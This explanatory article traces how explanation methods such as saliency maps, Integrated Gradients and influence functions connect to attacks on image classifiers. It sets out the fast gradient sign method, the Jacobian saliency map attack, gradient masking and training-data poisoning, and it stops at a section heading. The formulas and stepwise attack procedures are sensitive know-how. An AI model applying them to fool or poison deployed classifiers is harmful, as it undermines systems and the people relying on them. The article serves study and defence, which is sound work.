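# Using explanation methods to create adversarial images and poisoned training images

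## Explanation methods and attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "dog" or "fish". An explanation method works out what one of the model's predictions depends on, such as certain pixels in the picture or certain pictures in the training data. An attacker who wants the classifier to err needs much the same information. If a few pixels or training pictures decide a prediction, the attacker can alter those pixels or, with access to the training data, start with those pictures. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on privacy, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue more generally that explanations are useful because they reveal structure in a model beyond the prediction itself, and that an attacker can exploit that structure too.

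Some explanation methods calculate the same quantity that an attack algorithm starts with, while others are much less useful to an attacker. For test images, the connection between explanations and attacks goes back to work that began in 2013. For training images, it dates from Koh and Liang (2017), who used one statistical tool in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* both to trace predictions back to training data and to craft training images that cause a later error.

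### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. The function has adjustable constants called parameters, usually written θ. The equation y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, while an image network has millions.

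Training is the search for good parameter values. It requires examples, each an image x with its correct label y, and a loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the correct category a high score and large when it does not. The standard way to reduce the average loss is gradient descent. A gradient extends the slope of a curve to many variables. It lists how fast the output changes when each variable increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, if an image has two pixels with brightnesses a and b, and the loss near this image behaves like 3a − 2b, the gradient with respect to the pixels is (3, −2). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, brightening the second lowers it, and the first has the larger effect. Gradient descent instead computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the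 loss, and repeats.

The loss depends on the image as well as on the parameters, so its slope with respect to the pixels exists too. This is the input gradient. Lecture notes from a course at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, set the two uses side by side. Training holds the data fixed and searches over parameters:

min over θ of L(θ, x, y)

An attack on a finished model holds the parameters fixed and searches over small changes δ to the image:

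max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The searches for adversarial images and poisoned training images use the same loss and the same calculus, but altering a training image involves a longer chain of effects. The altered image changes the training loss, which changes the learned parameters, which in turn change the loss on the image the attacker is targeting.

### Families of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its importance to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe these scores as dividing the credit for the prediction among the features, and argue that no method does this without assumptions. Many methods, for example, compare the image with a reference, such as an all-black picture or a blurred copy, and the scores have meaning only relative to that reference. A score computed against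 an all-black picture may therefore not show an attacker how a barely visible change to the image would affect the prediction.

Gradient-based feature attribution computes its scores from the input gradient. In the simplest version, the explanation is the gradient itself, g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x), where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*). A saliency map is a picture of these values, usually without their signs. More elaborate versions include Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the network's internal activations to highlight regions.

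Perturbation-based feature attribution changes or masks parts of the input and records how the output responds, so it needs no gradient. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the responses near one input, and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. Noppel and Wressnegger's survey, a different one also called *SoK* for short, distinguishes explanation methods that require all of the model's parameters from those that require only its inputs and outputs. An outsider who can only query a model can run LIME on it but cannot directly compute its input gradient.

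Training-data attribution scores training examples instead of pixels. A training image's influence is positive if it improves the prediction on a given test image and negative if it worsens it. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) divide the methods into those that repeatedly retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that estimate the effect from gradients, which takes far less computation. Influence functions, a gradient-based method, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had a different weight or different pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd caution that an example's true influence can vary with the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the data and the random seed. This matters for attackers because they seldom control the victim's training run.

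The remaining families give something other than a list of scores:

- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. As Baniecki and Biecek note, it is a close relative of the adversarial example, with the purpose of interpreting the model instead of deceiving it.
- Logical explanations state conditions under which a prediction must hold. The main type, the abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features that, held fixed, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take.
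- Concept-based explanations relate a prediction to a property that people have a word for, such as how strongly the score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that methods for attributing predictions to features, training data and internal model components rely on the same few techniques, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. On this view, it is unsurprising that the link between explanation and attack was found both for pixels at test time and for training images.

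### Attacks on test images, on training images and on both

Attacks differ in what the attacker alters and when. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly at test time, leaving the trained model unchanged, so that the model misclassifies it. The US standards agency NIST (2025), whose taxonomy of attacks supplies much of the common vocabulary, calls this kind of attack evasion. The attacker may aim for one particular wrong category or for any wrong category.

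An adversarial training image, or poisoned image, is one that an attacker alters before training so that a model trained on it misclassifies a different image. The attacker does not alter this second image, called the target image. Poisoning can also severely reduce a model's overall accuracy, but explanation methods helped to create the kind that NIST calls targeted poisoning, which is meant to cause errors on a few chosen images. A developer who measures only overall accuracy could easily miss these errors.

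In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch or pattern, to some of the training images and later adds the same trigger to a test image. The model misclassifies images that contain the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although someone who can tamper with the training code can also use it to install a backdoor. A targeted poisoning attack uses no trigger, and the retrained model misclassifies the target image without any change to that image.

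Adversarial training has a confusingly similar name and is a defence. The developer generates adversarial examples from the training images, gives them their correct labels and trains on them. Mądry and colleagues write it as one search inside the other,

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

which means that at each step the developer finds the worst small change to the image and then adjusts the parameters to withstand it. So adversarial training makes a model harder to fool at test time, whereas an adversarial training image makes a model err.

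In an attack on explanations, the attacker alters an image or the model so that the explanation changes while the predicted category stays the same. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, distinguish these attacks from those that use an explanation as a tool, for example to choose which pixels to perturb. The two kinds of attack overlap when a defender relies on explanations to detect attacks, because the attacker then has reason to manipulate the explanation as well as fool the classifier.

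### Access to the model

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data, and can compute any gradient directly. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST gives the main reason for studying the case, which is to test a system and its defences against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the system's answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the scores change. If the answers are only labels, the attacker has to search for the boundary between categories, which tends to take more queries. Gray-box attackers fall between these two cases and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

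An attacker without access to the model can also train a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to craft an altered image, then tries the image on the target. If the attack works there too, it is said to transfer. According to NIST, attacks can transfer because different models often learn overlapping boundaries between categories. Surrogates matter even more for poisoning, because the victim's model does not yet exist when the attacker alters a training image. Unless the attacker can reproduce the victim's training run, every gradient comes from a surrogate.

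Oksuz and colleagues object that "black-box" now covers services that differ greatly for an attacker: some return only a label, some add a counterfactual explanation, and some return the full input gradient while keeping the parameters secret. They propose recording what the attacker knows about the model separately from what its interface discloses. They also observe that an attacker can sometimes derive an explanation from a surrogate model or from ordinary predictions, so switching off a service's explanations may not prevent explanation-based attacks.

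### Labels and the size of the change

Without restrictions, an attacker could trivially fool a classifier by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a fish. One restriction on poisoning attacks is the clean-label condition, under which the attacker does not control the labels and every altered image keeps a label that a human would call correct. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", so a person who checks the dataset finds nothing to fix.

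The perturbation bound limits how much an attack may change an image. The usual form caps the change to each pixel value at some ε, commonly 8 out of 255 levels. A pixel value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3 per cent of the full range. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition is max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. Such changes are generally hard to see, but because the cap applies to each value separately, the attacker may change all 150,528 values in the 224-pixel picture at once and choose the direction of each change.

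Other bounds limit the overall (Euclidean) length of δ, or the number of pixels that change. The choice of bound affects which explanations are useful to an attacker. Under a per-pixel cap, the attacker can change every pixel up to the cap, so a list of the important pixels adds little, and the useful information is whether to raise or lower each value. Such a list is valuable when the bound limits how many pixels can change. None of these measures is the same as human perception. Mądry and colleagues point to small rotations and shifts, which can change many pixel values while hardly changing how a picture looks to a person.

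### Three questions about explanations and attacks

Families of explanation methods differ in the information they give an attacker. The most useful information is a direction, which specifies whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. A location is less useful because it identifies the pixels or training images that matter but not how to change them. An explanation can be correct and informative for its reader without containing either.

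An attacker who already has the model (a white-box attacker) can compute the input gradient directly, so a published saliency map adds nothing new. For an outsider, the map may be the best information available. Oksuz and colleagues propose the right way to measure an explanation's contribution, which is the difference in an attack's success with and without the explanation, holding constant the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries. They find that many studies change something else at the same time, such as the optimiser or the way the attacker chooses queries. The success of an attack that uses an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation caused that success.

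Noppel and Wressnegger report that progress in explanation methods raised hopes of uncovering adversarial examples and backdoors, but caution that current methods do not themselves withstand manipulation. Koh and Liang suggested a different defensive use. The number an attacker uses to choose a training image also measures how much damage a change to that image could do, so a developer could compute it first to learn how exposed the model is.

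## 2013 to 2016: The input gradient as explanation and as attack

Saliency maps for deep image classifiers appeared in December 2013, and the best-known fast attack on those classifiers followed a year later. Both start by computing the input gradient with backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's layers. The map displays this gradient, and the attack moves the image along it.

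### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score of one category. For a linear classifier this is easy. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image x₀ it behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the derivatives of the score:

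S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

Here S_c is the score of category c. The map discards the signs of these weights and, for a colour picture, keeps only the largest of each pixel's three values:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

Simonyan and colleagues expected the large values to fall on the object. After some further image processing, they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but their network had been trained only on category labels. They also interpreted large derivatives as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This nearly describes how to attack the network, although their paper is about visualisation and does not discuss attacks.

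A second technique in the same paper resembles an attack even more closely. It keeps the network fixed, starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise S_c(x) − λ‖x‖², where the second term discourages extreme pixel values. The resulting images show features that the network associates with the category. An attacker runs much the same search, but starts from a real photograph and has to stay close to it.

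### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues had already found adversarial examples with a slow optimisation procedure. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, upwards where the gradient of the loss is positive and downwards where it is negative. In practice the attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. To reach a chosen wrong category t, the attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step, a version that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the original:

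x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The sign function follows from the per-pixel cap. If g is the gradient, a small change δ raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. Because the cap applies to each δᵢ separately, each term is largest when δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ, and the total rise is then about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. If the bound limited the Euclidean length of δ instead, the best step would be proportional to g, so the relative sizes of the gradient values would matter.

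The saliency map uses the derivative of a category score, and the attack uses the derivative of the loss. The usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct category. The model obtains its probabilities from the scores with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Differentiating gives

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓS_y + Σ p_c ∇ₓS_c, summed over the wrong categories c

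The loss gradient is therefore a weighted mixture of the gradients behind the saliency maps of all the categories. Following it lowers the correct category's score and raises the scores of the others, with most weight on the most likely ones. Simonyan and colleagues chose raw scores because a category's probability can rise just because the other scores fall, which would make a picture meant to show one category less clear. An attacker can use either effect. With only two categories, the mixture is a multiple of the gradient of the difference between their scores.

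Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple linear model misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the full range is visible, but they defended it because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. On ImageNet, they made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports later ImageNet tests with error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for ε between 2 and 32. The narrow range of error rates suggests that making a single step longer adds little, probably because the linear approximation holds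 only near the original image.

They also applied a gradient step to random noise, which makes the attack very similar to Simonyan and colleagues' technique for generating images. A single step towards a chosen category succeeded in 75.3 per cent of attempts, averaged over the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person.

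### Why the signs matter

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may move each value by 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker who follows the signs shifts the score by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

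√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Both attackers change every value by the same amount, but the informed one has about 55 times the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues used the general form of this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. If n weights have average size m, changing each pixel by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays tiny. Until then, researchers had tended to attribute adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

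The cancellation also explains why training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their MNIST network on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

The saliency map of the 3,072-value classifier is a uniform grey because every weight has the same absolute value. Its magnitudes are all correct, yet an attacker who has only the map does no better than chance. Most real maps are uneven, so an attacker can use them to find the influential pixels. But a map of absolute values doesn't show whether to increase or decrease a pixel's value, and taking the maximum over colours also removes the information about which colour to change.

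An attacker doesn't need to guess every sign correctly. If 60 per cent of the guesses in the example are right, the score shifts by (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.96 ≈ 0.19, about eleven times the typical random result. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point geometrically, showing that a perturbation only has to point partly in the gradient's direction and be large enough. A surrogate model's gradient can therefore be useful even if it only roughly matches the target's, and a service that releases signed gradients reveals much more than one that releases absolute values.

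### A saliency map designed for an attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) limited the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change, so it mattered which pixels to change. The paper redesigned the saliency map to include the direction of change as well as the location. The method became known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, after the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

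The attack on an MNIST classifier repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. With 784 pixels and ten digits it has 7,840 entries, each stating how fast one digit's score changes as one pixel brightens.
2. For each pixel i, find aᵢ, the derivative of the target digit's score, and bᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of the other nine scores. The adversarial saliency map gives the pixel a value of zero if aᵢ is negative or bᵢ is positive. Otherwise its value is aᵢ × |bᵢ|. A high value means that brightening this pixel raises the target score and lowers the others taken together.
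3. Search all pairs of pixels, add up the a values and the b values within each pair, and apply the same two conditions to the sums. Choose the pair with the largest product.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness, remove them from the search, and start again with the altered image. Stop when the classifier chooses the target digit or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The search uses pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, so it fails the first. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both. Searching pairs takes a lot of computation for larger images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image form more than 11 billion pairs.

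The attack takes its derivatives from the layer just before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme values that made the map less accurate. This choice also makes the second condition necessary, because raw scores can all rise together. The condition would be redundant for probabilities, which add up to 1, so that raising the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes.

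Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early digit-reading network that classified 99.41 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. They took 30,000 images and tried to make the network read each one as each of the nine other digits, changing at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10 per cent succeeded. Successful attacks changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Including failures, the average was 4.44 per cent. A version that darkened pixels succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of attempts.

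The changed pixels were visible as white specks, so the test was whether people could still read the digit. Participants recruited online correctly classified 95.3 per cent of unaltered images and about 90 per cent of images with up to 14.29 per cent of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, they classified 71 per cent correctly.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) introduced two later versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker doesn't have to choose a target category. In the second, the attacker also doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to brighten or darken pixels.

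An ordinary published saliency map is not enough for the attack. A map for the target digit would show the size of each aᵢ but not its sign, and would show nothing about bᵢ. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model and can recompute the whole table after every change.

### Averages of gradients

Raw saliency maps are often speckled and hard to read. Two popular methods from 2017, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, average many gradients to produce cleaner maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the formula for Integrated Gradients, which for one pixel value i is

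φᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from u to x

where f is the score of the predicted category and u is the reference image, often all black. The values φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(u), so the method divides the difference between the two scores among the pixels.

For a linear classifier, averaging loses nothing because the gradient is the same everywhere. The score φᵢ equals (xᵢ − uᵢ) times the weight, so an attacker who knows the reference can divide by (xᵢ − uᵢ) to recover the weight with its sign. This fails only when a pixel matches the reference, because its score is then zero however large its gradient. With an all-black reference, every black pixel scores zero. Black pixels make up most of a picture of a digit, and they are the ones Papernot and colleagues' attack has the most room to brighten.

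For a deep network, the average gradient can also point the wrong way. Take a one-pixel model with f(x) = x(1.6 − x), an all-black reference and a pixel at 0.9. The average slope from 0 to 0.9 is +0.7, which suggests that darkening the pixel will lower the score. But the slope at 0.9 is −0.2, so darkening it slightly raises the score. Integrated Gradients correctly accounts for the change in score between the black reference and the current image, but an attacker making a small change needs the slope at the current image. If the score has levelled off there and the local gradient is almost zero, the average may still contain a usable direction from earlier on the path.

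SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Because averaging gradients gives the gradient of the average score, the result estimates the input gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the mean score over noisy copies of x. The result keeps sign information if the method doesn't take absolute values before averaging, but it loses detail that flips from one noisy copy to the next. For a very small perturbation bound, losing this detail hurts the attack, because the best first step depends on the exact gradient at x. For a larger bound, the smoothed direction may work as well or better, because it holds over more of the region that the image will cross.

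In the 3,072-value example, the attack succeeds entirely by adding up weights that would each look negligible in a saliency map. Readers tend to regard this speckle as clutter, but a map without it can be a worse guide to what an attacker could do under a per-pixel cap.

### Gradient size and distance to the boundary

If a large gradient means that small changes have large effects, the size of the gradient ought to indicate how vulnerable an image is. The linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues used turns this into an estimate. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the score of the correct category minus the score of a rival. The model switches to the rival when the margin reaches zero. A small change δ alters the margin to about

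m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

Under a per-pixel cap of ε, the attacker can reduce the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of ∇m, written ‖∇m‖₁. Setting the result to zero gives the smallest cap that should suffice:

ε* ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₁

If the change to the image is bounded in Euclidean length, the estimate divides the margin by the gradient's Euclidean length instead of the sum of its absolute values. When there are several rival classes, the estimate is the distance to the nearest one. In the 3,072-value example, the absolute weights add up to 30.72, so an image with a margin of 0.5 has an estimated distance of 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016, or just over 4 levels out of 255. An image with the same gradient but a margin of 2 would need a change of about 17 levels.

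The size of a gradient alone is a poor measure of how close an image is to the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every score gradient ten times larger but leaves the predicted classes and the distance to the boundary unchanged. A published saliency map is even less informative, because software commonly rescales its values to fill the range from black to white.

Papernot and colleagues tried a different indicator, called adversarial distance. It is the share of entries in the first adversarial saliency map that are zero, so a high value means that the attacker can change few pixels (or, in their experiments, pairs of pixels) to push the classifier towards the target digit. Averaged over 1,000 images, it broadly matched their measurements of which digits were hard to turn into which others. They proposed that defenders use it to find vulnerable images without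 running the attack.

### Small gradients on models that are easy to fool

The distance estimate fails badly when the gradient at x doesn't reflect how the model behaves on nearby inputs. Researchers call such gradients obfuscated or masked. The model looks robust to anyone who relies on gradients, but an attacker who finds another method can still fool it.

One cause is that the model may be nearly certain of the correct answer. In that case (1 − p_y) and all the rival probabilities in the formula for the loss gradient are close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes however the scores change with the input. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced this effect. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the developer trains a network with a softmax that first divides the scores by a large number T, called the temperature, and then trains a second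 network of the same size on the first one's probabilities. The second network omits the division when it is used, which makes it extremely confident. With T = 20, for example, a gap of 5 between two scores after division is a gap of 100 without it, and the wrong category's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Defensive distillation stopped Papernot and colleagues' attack. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces this to a weakness in the attack, which treats all changes in the raw scores as equally important, however little they affect the final probabilities. Distillation makes that weakness much worse. If the attack uses the probabilities instead, the gradient vanishes, but dividing the scores by the temperature T, as in training, restores it. Against the modified attack, the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

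The problem was common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvents seven of them. In one of its methods, now a standard test, the attacker replaces any part of the model that has no useful derivative with a similar function that has one, but only for the backward calculation. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) applies this test to classifiers that first run an optimisation loop to convert the image into a set of parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attack bypassed the loop, so the loop had weakened the gradients without removing the adversarial direction.

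In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found uninformative gradients in models with no added defence. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard gradient attacks failed on their three convolutional networks, and some images resisted even when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. That cannot be real robustness, because an unlimited attacker could replace an empty bubble with a filled one. Numerical instability had made the computed gradients zero. The attacks worked once they used a loss based on the difference between the two class scores. Printing and scanning the altered ballots weakened the attacks considerably, but some could still affect a close race.

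Several signs can reveal such models. A one-step attack may outperform a repeated one, or an attack from a surrogate may outperform one that uses the model's own gradients. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the second sign in models adversarially trained with the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a checklist of such signs and also confirms that accuracy falls towards zero as the perturbation bound grows. *DRIFT* (2025) describes another check, which moves an image slightly forwards and backwards along ten random directions and compares the measured change in loss with the change that the gradient predicts. This detects an incorrect gradient, but a saturated model can pass because its loss really is flat near the image. The study therefore also reports the gradient's size.

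A saliency map computed from the loss or the probabilities has the same weakness. A saturated softmax can make the map blank or faint, so a blank or faint map is not evidence that the image is safe.

### How adversarial training changes saliency maps

Some training methods reduce both input gradients and vulnerability to attack. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) penalises large input gradients during training, which improves both robustness and interpretability. Adversarial training does something similar without an explicit penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a linear classifier in 2014. The worst change under a per-pixel cap of ε reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training against it discourages a large sum of absolute weights. They also noticed that adversarial training made the weights of a deeper network more localised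 and easier to interpret.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer. It proves that a close variant of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one with low complexity and a small average sum of absolute input gradients. The result holds as the data and the network grow and the perturbation bound shrinks at a suitable rate. A penalty on that sum favours sparse gradients, with most values near zero, because small values spread over many pixels add much more to the sum than to the Euclidean length. If a gradient has length 1, for example, giving one further pixel a value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum but only about 0.00005 to the length. The paper does not extend the proof to deeper networks.

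Their experiments included deeper networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the maps became sparser as the training bound increased. Even a small bound had a clear effect and reduced accuracy only slightly. Few gradient values were exactly zero, but many more were close to it. When Lunk and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations with a Euclidean bound instead, the total gradient changed, but the maps did not become sparser on a measure that ignores overall scale. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the shape of the bound rather than from robustness alone.

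If an attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the fast gradient sign method raises the loss, to first order, by that amount times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training that reduces this sum therefore removes speckle from the saliency map and also partly weakens the attack. Bhusal and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a repeated gradient attack from 4.8 to 54.3 per cent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. The Gini index of the saliency maps, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the total, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. On ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, they trained with a much smaller bound on the pixel changes, and the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

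Adversarial training also made the maps change less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the model's output. This ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and also rose on the other two datasets. The increase may overstate the problem, because adversarial training is meant to steady the output, and a steadier output raises the ratio even if the map behaves as before. Smoothing the network's internal activations during training lowered the ratio on all three datasets, though barely on CIFAR-10. In a study with 65 graduate students, the average rating for whether a map gave sufficient information rose from 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training to 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added.

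A model can produce a clean, stable explanation map while relying on the wrong features, such as the background behind an animal. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises this objection to earlier methods that aim only to keep explanations stable, including under deliberate distortion, and adds a training term that rewards the model for using the intended features.

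## 2017: Influence functions used to alter training images

Saliency maps and fast gradient sign attacks both treat the trained model as fixed. An attacker who alters training data needs a gradient that also accounts for how the change affects training. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) derived such a gradient for an older kind of classifier. Five years later, Koh and Liang derived an equivalent one through work on explanation methods.

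### Poisoning support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two categories with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the examples on either side. Only the examples nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, known as support vectors, determine where it lies. If one of them moves slightly, the boundary moves slightly too, as long as the same examples remain support vectors. The equations that a trained SVM satisfies must still hold after this change. Biggio and colleagues differentiated these equations to find how fast the boundary shifts as each pixel of one training image changes, and used the result to calculate how fast the errors on other images rise.

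Their attacker copies an image from one category, labels it as the other and adds it to the training set. The attacker then changes the image's pixels slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on a separate set of images, updates the SVM and repeats. In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The false label alone caused part of the increase, and optimising the pixels added considerably to it.

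The attack gradually straightened a 7 labelled as a 1 until it resembled a 1, a change that anyone who looked at the image could have noticed. It also lowered overall accuracy, which a developer would probably notice. The attacker had to control the label, which Biggio and colleagues called an important practical limitation because people often assign the labels.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the method to a broad family of models. They wrote poisoning as one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses the training data D to minimise

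(how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker has changed the data)

where the model is whatever the learner obtains by training on D. Nested problems like this are very hard in general. But if the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips to get stuck in, the condition that its slope is zero can stand in for the whole inner optimisation. Differentiating that condition shows how the learned parameters respond to each number in the data.

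One of their demonstrations used the number of days a Wisconsin lake was frozen in each of 101 years, and the attacker wanted to hide the downward trend. When the size of the attack was measured by the sum of the squared changes, the best attack shifted every year's figure a little. When it was measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack altered only the last year's figure, by a large amount. As with test images, the measure determines whether the attacker needs to know which direction to change every value or which single value matters most.

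Mei and Zhu also explained that training a model to withstand altered test inputs is the wrong defence against poisoning, because it relies on clean training data. They suggested using the calculation to identify the data most likely to be attacked, so that people could check it first.

### The influence of one training example

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate. Koh and Liang trace them to work by Hampel, Jaeckel and Cook. The early datasets were tiny, and one study from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

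The derivation begins with the average training loss over n examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. The slope is zero there, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0, where every ∇ without a subscript is a gradient with respect to the parameters. Now give one training example (x, y) a small extra weight η. Training then minimises R(θ) + ηL(θ, x, y), and the minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The slope must be zero at the new minimum as well:

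∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + η∇L(θ̂ + Δ, x, y) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The second term already contains the small number η, so evaluating it at θ̂ instead of θ̂ + Δ makes a negligible difference. This leaves HΔ + η∇L(θ̂, x, y) ≈ 0, or

Δ ≈ −η H⁻¹ ∇L(θ̂, x, y)

To see the effect on a target image (x\*, y\*), let v = ∇L(θ̂, x\*, y\*) be the gradient of its loss. Then

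change in the target's loss ≈ −η v · H⁻¹ ∇L(θ̂, x, y)

Removing a training image means setting η to −1/n, so the formula estimates, without retraining, the effect of leaving out any image. Used as an explanation, the formula ranks the training images by how much each one helped or hurt a particular prediction.

### The influence of a change in its pixels

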